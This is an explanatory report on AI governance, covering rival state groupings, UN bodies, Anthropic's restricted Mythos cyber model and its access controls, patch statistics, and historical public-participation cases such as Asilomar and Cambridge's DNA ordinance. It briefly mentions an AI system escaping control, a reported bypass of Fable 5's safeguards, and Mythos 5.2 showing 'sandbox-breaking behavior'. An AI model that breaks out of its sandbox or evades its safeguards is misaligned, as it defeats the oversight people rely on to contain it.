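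China's foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". China has also proposed a grouping of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, none of them Western and few of them African. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organization had produced few clear commitments, but they also complained that Pax Silica had no public plan. Many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models.

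The two groupings resemble Intelsat and its socialist rival Intersputnik more than they resemble a nuclear test treaty. They compete for members by offering technology and supplies, and neither has adopted a safety rule that restrains its leading country. A country that joins either one may gain chips or training for its engineers, but it will have no more say than before over how the leading developers build their models.

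### Everyone at one table

The United Nations has set up two bodies that include far more countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all five UN regions. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. UN members committed to the Dialogue in September 2024, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, almost 22 months later.

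Neither body can make binding rules. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise its assessment of the evidence. The panel's first report found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear.

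The Dialogue's six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A small group of leading AI powers would probably miss this difference, because its members already have that capacity. The difference suggests that many governments would want something in return for accepting safety rules, as countries without nuclear weapons did in 1968.

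| Arrangement | Members | Timetable | Powers | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies, with the US government | Signed September 2026; minimum standards due January 2027 | None in law | Deadlines for auditors, standards and board reviews |
| Planned standards body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Proposed July 2026; no start date | Undecided | A plan |
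| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Agreed May 2026; set up that September | None to make or enforce rules | A verbal understanding on military AI; a warning channel not working in mid-November |
| San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | 11 months after Pax Silica's launch | Coordinated action by members | A published declaration |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Three-year mandate | Assesses evidence | A first report |
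| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states, plus other participants | July 2026 and May 2027 | Discussion | One session |

The small groups each signed something in less time than the UN bodies took to start, but no group had a finished safety rule by early December. So far, the small groups have mostly been faster at announcing intentions. The UN bodies have the advantage in coverage but may not keep it, since the Dialogue's mandate provides for only one more session.

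### When outsiders can defeat a rule

Whether a small group's rule works when others don't join depends partly on how the harm arises. Fallout from nuclear tests accumulates, so when the countries responsible for most atmospheric tests stopped, the air became much cleaner even though France and China continued. But a single developer could cause an entire disaster with an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control.

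Partial coverage can still help with this second kind of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. If eight of them adopt a rule that removes their share of the risk, the chance falls to 4%. But the rule may also send customers and staff to the two developers outside it. If those two developers then grow faster and take more risks, so that each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total rises to 19%. Outsiders can therefore cancel a rule's benefit by taking over the work that its members give up.

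A rule is more likely to survive this pressure if it binds the strongest rivals. The Partial Test Ban included both superpowers, so neither had to fear that its own restraint would benefit the other. The White House accord restrains American companies and no Chinese ones, which gives its signatories a reason to keep its standards light. An agreement between just the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power that the UN panel counted. It would leave outsiders less to exploit than an agreement among any other small group, at least while dangerous models need enormous data centres.

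A club can also try to deny outsiders the means to compete, as the San Francisco Declaration does with sensitive technology. This works only until outsiders can make their own. General Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium, but this delayed the Soviet Union for much less time than he expected. Bessent believes China is probably many years behind in chips, but Trump has warned that if the United States doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves." The club might negotiate with China before then, while it still has chips to offer.

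Rules spread most easily to countries that lose little by joining, which is why more than 100 governments accepted a nuclear test ban within months. Countries that expect a real loss need something in return, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might offer access to safe models, help with testing and a share of the votes on later rules. It would also have to let newcomers confirm that the founders were following the rules, because a country has little reason to limit its own developers based on an unwritten understanding between two presidents.

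A rule can also spread through national law. If Congress made the accord's audits a condition of selling AI in the United States, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to comply, whether or not their governments had agreed to the audits. Such a law would do little about a foreign developer that let anyone download its model for free, because that developer would have no American sales to lose. People could also keep using copies of the model even if the developer's government later signed a treaty.

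## Does giving a chosen few early access protect those left out?

When no rule can stop a dangerous capability from spreading, whoever has it first can still use their lead to help others prepare. The software industry has long done this with disclosure embargoes, in which a person who finds a security flaw tells only the people who can repair it until a repair exists. In 2026 Anthropic applied the same idea to an AI model, Claude Mythos, which can find thousands of such flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair the software that everyone else depends on.

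### How an embargo works

A public warning about a flaw reaches attackers and defenders at the same time, so an embargo gives the defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the Mythos programme, sets out the usual timetable. The finder publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Those 45 days give users time to install the patch before attackers can read how the flaw works.

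People outside the embargo don't know about the risk they face, so they can't switch off the faulty program or watch for attacks on it. If attackers had a 5% chance each month of finding the flaw themselves (an invented figure), they would have a 14% chance of finding it during a three-month embargo and a 30% chance during a seven-month one. But publishing at once would tell every attacker about the flaw before any patch existed. An embargo is therefore usually good for outsiders if it is short and ends with a patch they can use. It also depends on every member keeping quiet, because one leak ends it for all, much as one rash actor is enough in the unilateralist's curse.

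### Spectre and Meltdown

The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown were unusually hard to keep under embargo. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and carrying them out early. In 2017 researchers discovered that wrong guesses left traces from which a malicious program could work out passwords and other secrets. Google's researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on 1 June. Other researchers found them independently within months, so attackers might have done so too.

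The repairs needed help from the people who wrote operating systems and ran large data centres, so the group grew to include Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers. Intel reportedly told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government, whose computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the news. Smaller cloud companies such as DigitalOcean and Joyent were also left out, as were the volunteers who maintain the OpenBSD operating system.

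The group planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing, without explanation, to make a change that would slow computers down. The Register, a technology news site, worked out much of the story and published it on 2 January. The companies confirmed it the next day.

By then, the largest cloud companies had protected most of their customers, while their smaller competitors were only starting. Nobody has shown that attackers used the flaws during the seven months of secrecy, so the embargo probably protected outsiders while it lasted, but it left many of them without a repair when it ended. Early access did not guarantee a good repair either. Later that January, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it was making computers restart unexpectedly.

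The companies had chosen members mainly for their ability to make repairs. That is a sensible test, but it left out the emergency team, which could have prepared warnings for everyone else.

### The first months of Project Glasswing

In an ordinary embargo, only the people who can repair a software flaw are told about it at first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave its partners a tool for finding flaws, the model Mythos Preview, which they could use on private code that no outsider would ever check for them. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

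Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed in OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. OpenBSD's developers, whom the chip companies had left out in 2017, had a patch ready before Anthropic publicly described the flaw.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteers who maintain open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

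Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company expected many other AI companies to have similar models between December 2026 and June 2027, which left 6 to 12 months for repairs, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

### Waiting outside

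European governments could do little in April except ask questions. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic. It had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it and published its findings, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Decoder put the difference down to expertise, because the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models. Choosing testers by expertise is reasonable, but it favours those who already have access, since an agency can't build a record without models to test.

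By mid-May, the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access to its most advanced cyber AI model. Washington was also an obstacle. It opposed wider access on security grounds, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the Commission's AI Office and to European companies and governments. That offer made exclusion from Anthropic's model less damaging, although OpenAI could have withdrawn it.

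Banks complained too, because many run old software of their own. Several large American banks had Mythos by 21 April, when CNA carried a Reuters report that European banks might get it within days or weeks. That day Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called for all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse. Early access does give a bank an advantage over its rivals. But each new user adds another way the model could be stolen or misused, so his two aims may conflict unless every bank can keep it secure.

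ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, eventually joined Glasswing. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects that ENISA had to petition a private American company for weeks before it could see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure. It also questions who counts as a defender, since the best-known early partners were companies already large enough to be included.

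### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to selected organisations. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

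Anthropic explained its objections that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Amazon's cloud division was a Glasswing partner.

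Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the American companies Dragos and Cisco had kept access to the older Mythos Preview and that ENISA had lost it. A decision made without any European government left an agency responsible for protecting 27 countries worse off than two private firms.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations while Anthropic worked with the government on widening access.

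The interruption was short, and there is no public evidence that it led to an attack. But it showed allies that Washington could withdraw a defensive tool overnight, so Pax Silica members have some reason for their worry about keeping access to American models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the July summit, European allies were demanding access and building their own defence AI. Bostrom expects rivals shut out of an AGI project to respond in much the same way.

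### Who has access now

Anthropic has since replaced invitations with applications. On 6 October it opened a larger Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply for one of three levels of access and existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. The latest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Verified organisations can use it directly. Claude Enterprise subscribers can use it without verification, but only through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block high-risk security work.

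Access spread slowly, as Indian companies' experience shows. Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and the industry association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian firms maintain code used worldwide. Some unnamed Indian organisations were among those that joined in June. In late November, Data Ingenious, a company in Jaipur, said it had received Mythos 5.2, more than seven months after the first partners got Mythos Preview. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) noted that the company did not say which level of access it had or what it had used the model for.

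The programme has therefore widened much as advocates of staged inclusion would want, though Anthropic did not fix the timetable in advance. The new participants can use the model, but they have no vote on who joins next or when Anthropic releases a more capable version. Verification is also open only to paying customers, and a small hospital or town council may have neither the money nor the staff to benefit.

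### From flaws found to flaws patched

Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody repairs it. The best public figures come from the running count that Anthropic publishes for its own search of open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the May count, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
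| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled in five months, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week over that period. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some reports are false alarms or describe flaws that maintainers will decide not to fix, and Anthropic may miss unannounced patches. The real backlog is therefore probably smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for maintainers to clear it before other companies have similar models.

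Most of what Claude found has not reached the maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, of which Anthropic had passed on only 1,862. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without this check. Anyone who stole the unreported findings could use them to attack much of the world's software.

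Outside experts have questioned Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic does publish hashes, or digital fingerprints, of many findings, which let outsiders check later that it has not altered them, but a hash does not show that a flaw is serious.

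In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the published records after about five months. He found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it is not a neutral judge, but Anthropic itself lowered some totals in November after finding many duplicates. Anthropic's headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws may also be too high if it relies on the model's own ratings.

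The open-source count leaves out patches that Glasswing partners made to their own products, where progress was probably faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. But there is no public figure for how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

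### What reaches outsiders

Firefox is the clearest case of early access helping people who never had it. Anyone, anywhere, who installs the update gets all 271 repairs. Patches to Linux and to wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, protect users in the same way. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. For shared software like this, who holds the model matters little as long as the maintainers receive the reports and have time to act on them.

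A patch protects a device only once it is installed, and some machines, such as old routers and medical equipment, rarely or never get updates. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to work out what was wrong with it, and AI makes this faster. Releasing many patches at once can therefore increase the danger for anyone who is slow to install them.

Early access does least to protect software that only one organisation uses. A hospital might have 100 serious software flaws, 60 in shared software and 40 in its own patient-records system. If the makers of the shared software patch half of their flaws and the hospital installs four fifths of those patches, 24 flaws disappear and 76 remain, of which an attacker may need only one. Nobody in Glasswing will look for the flaws in the patient-records system, so the hospital needs a capable model itself, or someone it trusts to use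 one on its behalf.

European banks were in this position. In July the European Central Bank told banks to close gaps in their defences against AI-assisted attacks by 31 October, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026). The order also covered the European units of American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, which had been using Mythos since April. A European bank without the model presumably had to meet the same deadline. It could use public models, which find many flaws but probably not the subtlest ones. Even after months of repairs, Mozilla found that it could discover roughly twice as many flaws with Mythos 5.2 as with the previous version.

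### Chosen by a company or by a government

Anthropic and the US government left people out for different reasons. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of those it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours large companies, but it also helps outsiders, because the model is used on code that both rely on. The government's order in June sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they would use the model to attack or defend, since some foreigners, such as a German engineer who maintains part of Linux, do more for American security than most Americans do.

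A company also has commercial reasons for its choice of partners. Partners given free credits may later become paying customers, and a security firm with Mythos can offer a better service than a competitor without it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told POLITICO he was deeply concerned that companies were making such decisions instead of regulators.

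A government has a better claim to decide than a company, at least for its own citizens, who can vote it out. It may also know about threats that a company does not, and it can apply one rule to every developer. But its mandate ends at the border, like that of the German central bank in Scharpf's example. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Neither the June order nor Anthropic's own selection of partners in April met that standard. Anthropic chose its partners privately and left more than 40 of them unnamed.

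An excluded country often needed the consent of both Anthropic and Washington. Anthropic could refuse the European Commission on its own, and Washington could object when Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations. Both understandably feared admitting a careless user, but neither had to answer to the people it kept waiting. A published test for admission, with reasons for each refusal and an independent person to hear appeals, would give outsiders some protection without giving everyone access to the model. Anthropic's three levels of access are a step towards such a test, but Anthropic still decides who passes.

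## What happens when the public takes part?

Anthropic chose who could use its most dangerous model, and everyone else could only apply. Biologists held a similar power in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and had to judge whether the work was safe. They first wrote rules among themselves. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then halted some of the experiments while a panel of residents considered whether to allow them. Both groups examined the same technique within two years of each other, so the two cases allow an unusually close comparison between experts deciding alone and the public taking part.

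### Scientists write their own rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and another biologist telephoned him to object. Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 a new method had made joining DNA much easier, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of the study.

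In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975.

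About 150 people took part in the Asilomar conference, about 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Almost all were molecular biologists, and Berg had drawn up the final list. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the end. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent a letter arguing that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". Participants never formally discussed the letter. The group had no one there to argue for it, and one member later said that sending a single left-wing delegate would have been "a set-up".

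The organisers also kept some questions off the agenda. David Baltimore of MIT opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological weapons, although he thought the technique might be the most potent yet for making them. One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use, but the organisers left this out of their statement (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). By then, the Soviet Union had begun a weapons programme that used the technique.

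The ethics of altering human beings received little attention either, though *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes years of earlier debate about it in the press. When Berg presented his plans at a summer school in 1971, the students argued about it until midnight. He would have preferred to talk about health hazards, which took up most of the discussion at Asilomar. Keeping to laboratory safety probably allowed the participants to agree in under four days. The weapons question arguably belonged to governments anyway, and a treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month later. But nobody had asked the public whether laboratory safety was its main concern.

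On the last morning, the participants voted by show of hands on a statement that the organisers had written overnight. Only four or five voted against it, one of them complaining that he could not support wording he had not seen. Under it, work could resume with precautions that grew stricter with the risk, but some experiments still had to wait. The evening before, lawyers had warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulators. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

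The next day, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and drew largely on Asilomar. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. Laboratories that took federal money had to follow them, but private companies did not.

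Experts deciding alone produced working rules seven months after calling for a pause, and restricted their own research to do so. They also erred towards caution. Participants at a 1977 conference dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous infection, and NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. The scientists did well on the narrow question of safety, but they alone had chosen that question, and many of them wanted to do the experiments.

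### Cambridge asks its residents

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory with P3 containment, the second-strictest level, in a crowded part of Cambridge. In February 1976 it used a local newspaper's classified pages to announce a public meeting. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the notice mentioned tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Few people came. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from a newspaper article in June, and the city council held its first hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines.

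On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written that year, says the vote covered only work needing P3 or P4 containment, but some later histories say it covered all recombinant DNA research. The council later extended the pause by three months.

The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents as its members, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, and a businessman who had once been mayor. In a letter held in the records of the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had decided against a panel of scientists because the dispute was between scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already taken a side. He also decided against mixing supporters and opponents with neutral members, because the two camps would spend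 their time trying to win the neutral members over.

The board was less of a cross-section than this suggests. Two of its members were doctors, and another, Sheldon Krimsky, was an academic sympathetic to Science for the People. Sullivan had picked every member himself. But the board could hire consultants, see the plans for the laboratory and ask for reports from the universities' own safety committees. *A Controversy On Tape* says the nine members met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides.

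Their task was as narrow as Asilomar's. Sullivan asked them only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, and they reported that the "philosophical issues" were outside that task. The public gained a say in how much risk to accept, but not in whether scientists should redesign living things.

The board recommended allowing the research, and on 7 February 1977 the council agreed by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required everything in the NIH guidelines and added further conditions. It banned the most dangerous class of experiments and required all P3 experiments to use specially weakened organisms. Universities had to train staff, monitor whether bacteria were surviving in their workers' guts, report unusual illnesses and put a community representative on their safety committees. A new city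 committee would inspect laboratories. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

The Harvard Crimson reported that the biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides of the debate over the research, both admired the board's work. It is impossible to say whether the extra conditions made anyone safer, because none of the feared accidents had happened anywhere by the time Fredrickson wrote, 15 years later. The board also said that the loss of research money or scientists "was never an issue in the deliberations". It meant this as proof of independence, but a panel that ignores what would be lost by saying no may say it too readily, though this one didn't.

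### Seven months, and the decades after

Seven months passed between the council's first vote and its last, but some scientists lost more time than that. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT, in New York or further away. Baltimore complained that the ordinance forbade work that NIH allowed, and told MIT's provost, "We need to be cloning now." The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare centre, because he feared delays at home. In his case, the local rule shifted the work and any risk it carried to another place instead of stopping it.

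The ordinance did not drive the industry away. When the new biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its investors warned that Cambridge would restrict its activities. But Biogen's finance director concluded that in Cambridge the battle "has been fought", while the surrounding cities were still uncertain. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring, and objected only to a yearly review in which it might lose its permit after spending millions of dollars on the building.

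A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, learned the same lesson when it tried to avoid Cambridge. It chose a site in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA because no universities there did such research. One of the founders offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. Two hundred residents came to discuss the plan in early 1981, but they were not reassured, and the city refused a permit. The company opened in Boston after another dispute, then moved to Cambridge in 1982.

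*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that Cambridge's ordinance, then the most restrictive in the United States, ended up anchoring the industry in the city. By 2024, 90 communities around Boston had passed rules of their own. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) contrasts the fearful debates in outlying towns with Cambridge, where residents "feel protected by the process". The department runs that process, so it is not a neutral source, but the companies' behaviour supports its account.

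The evidence shows that strict rules which residents had helped to make were compatible with fast growth, and that some investors preferred them to having no rules, but saying that the ordinance created the industry would overstate its role. Biogen's scientists mainly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and biotechnology also grew quickly in California, where companies favoured towns with lenient rules. Money also changed minds. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci privately told its chief executive that he would "roast" him at the hearing but wanted the company and its taxes.

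### A balloon that never flew

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project to study a way of cooling the planet. A balloon would release a small amount of reflective particles high in the atmosphere, and instruments would measure what they did. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the unilateralist's curse with one country cooling the whole world, and SCoPEx was a tiny version of that step. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles.

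In late February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the organisers cancel a test flight for Harvard's geoengineering project. The council had not been involved in the planning and objected after learning of the flight, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023). Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences". The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard's own advisory committee recommended that the researchers consult people in Sweden before doing any work there. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) said this would probably delay the launch until 2022. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

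One explanation is that the consultation came too late. *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* reports that the researchers and the committee had planned to seek public views only once they began releasing particles. The researchers may have thought that a flight that released nothing did not need anyone's agreement, but the Saami saw it as the first step of a programme that others had already decided to carry out over the land where the Saami lived. Their supporters cited the United Nations declaration on indigenous peoples, which calls for consent before a project starts.

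The other explanation is that consultation gave opponents a veto over a harmless test. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, a campaigners' account, argues that no consultation could resolve the dangers of the technology, and quotes the head of a Swedish conservation society calling for "a global permanent stop". According to the same account, the opponents wrote in their letter that there was no acceptable reason to run SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else. If they meant this, they would also have refused if asked a year earlier. Stopping the research also affected people in hot, poor countries who might one day want to know whether such cooling works, and nobody consulted them.

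Both explanations seem partly right. By asking late, the researchers lost any trust they might have won, but asking early probably would not have satisfied people who opposed the technology itself. The objectors had no world body where they could contest whether anyone should cool the planet. They could stop a balloon in Kiruna, so they directed their broader opposition at that.

### Asking before there is anything to release

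Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, tried to avoid this problem by going to the public first. Ticks in the north-eastern United States often pick up Lyme disease from white-footed mice, and he wanted to engineer mice that were immune and could pass the immunity on to their young. Releasing them would change the surroundings of everyone living nearby, so he took the idea to the Massachusetts islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, where the disease is common, before his team had made any of the mice.

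The islanders helped choose which kind of immunity the researchers would pursue. Because many preferred mice with only mouse DNA, the team gave up the idea of a gene drive, a genetic mechanism that spreads a trait through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance. Residents also pointed out possible ecological effects that the scientists had missed. Kokotajlo expects the same benefit from letting outsiders examine AGI.

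The islands were an easier setting than Kiruna because the people who would bear the risk would also be spared the disease, and the sea would slow the spread of the mice to places whose residents had not agreed. A technology with worldwide effects has no such boundary. One disadvantage of consulting early is that people have to judge a description rather than a finished product, so the islanders would need another chance to refuse once there were mice to release.

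### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Anthropic has surveyed far more people about AI than any of these projects consulted. For the first Anthropic Public Record, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States online between 1 November and 11 December 2025 and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic published the results in June 2026.

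Of those surveyed, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts. The low trust in international bodies is awkward for advocates of inclusion, because handing decisions to such a body might give the decisions a better claim to normative legitimacy, but few Americans would trust them more as a result.

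The survey's respondents could pick three answers when asked what should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. Legal liability for companies came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth with 44%. Independent watchdogs "with real power" got 29%, and slowing development for safety got 27%.

The last figure does not mean that 73% oppose slowing down. Someone who wanted a complete halt might have used their three choices on other answers, or thought that putting safety first already covered it. The 71% is also less solid than it looks. When respondents were asked how heavily the government should be involved in each of eight areas, a majority favored more than a minimal role only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

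The way Anthropic counted answers also affected the results. It let people flag any number of fears and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", which put job loss at 64%. It limited hopes to three per person, which put curing diseases at 48%. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not comparable, so they don't show that Americans fear AI more than they welcome it. With nearly 52,000 respondents, the national sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points, but a large sample doesn't remove the effect of the wording.

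A poll also can't show what people would think after hearing evidence and weighing drawbacks. It records opinion on one date, and this one surveyed only people living in the United States, four months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. People who use AI every day at work and at home were less inclined to want it slowed, so opinion may shift as use spreads, though these early adopters may just be more enthusiastic by temperament. Anthropic's published results include no question on whether anyone should build superintelligence, so they can't show whether public opinion would meet the condition for lifting the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence.

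### From opinions to deliberation

A citizens' assembly tries to make up for what polls lack by giving members time to question experts and argue before they make recommendations. Organisers draw the members by lot so that the group resembles the population. Drawing lots would have removed one doubt about the Cambridge board, whose members were all appointed by the city manager. An assembly on AI could also recruit across borders and include people whose governments don't represent them, if those governments let them speak freely.

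In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote online on principles for an AI model's behaviour, and used the results to train an experimental model. Coinspeaker's *Anthropic Unveils Collective Constitutional AI Project* (2023) reported the company's claim that the public had never before helped to direct a language model in this way. Anthropic later added one of the principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to Claude 3's constitution, the document that sets out the values it trains the model to follow. The participants had changed a real product, though only slightly. They voted on how a model should behave, but not on whether Anthropic should build it or how soon.

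Anthropic's more recent efforts have been broader but have given participants less power. It used an AI interviewer to question 81,000 Claude users, who it says came from 159 countries. The interviews reached far beyond the United States but left out everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people who avoid AI because they object to it. In May 2026 Anthropic described conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, which it hoped "might inform" Claude's constitution and the tests it runs on its models. Anthropic had sought these people out for their expertise and did not promise them a vote.

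When Anthropic published the Public Record, it did not name any decision that the survey had changed. It said its proposals for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block dangerous models were relevant to the findings, but did not claim that the findings had prompted them. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so it was honest to publish how few people trust such companies, but doing so did not oblige it to change its plans.

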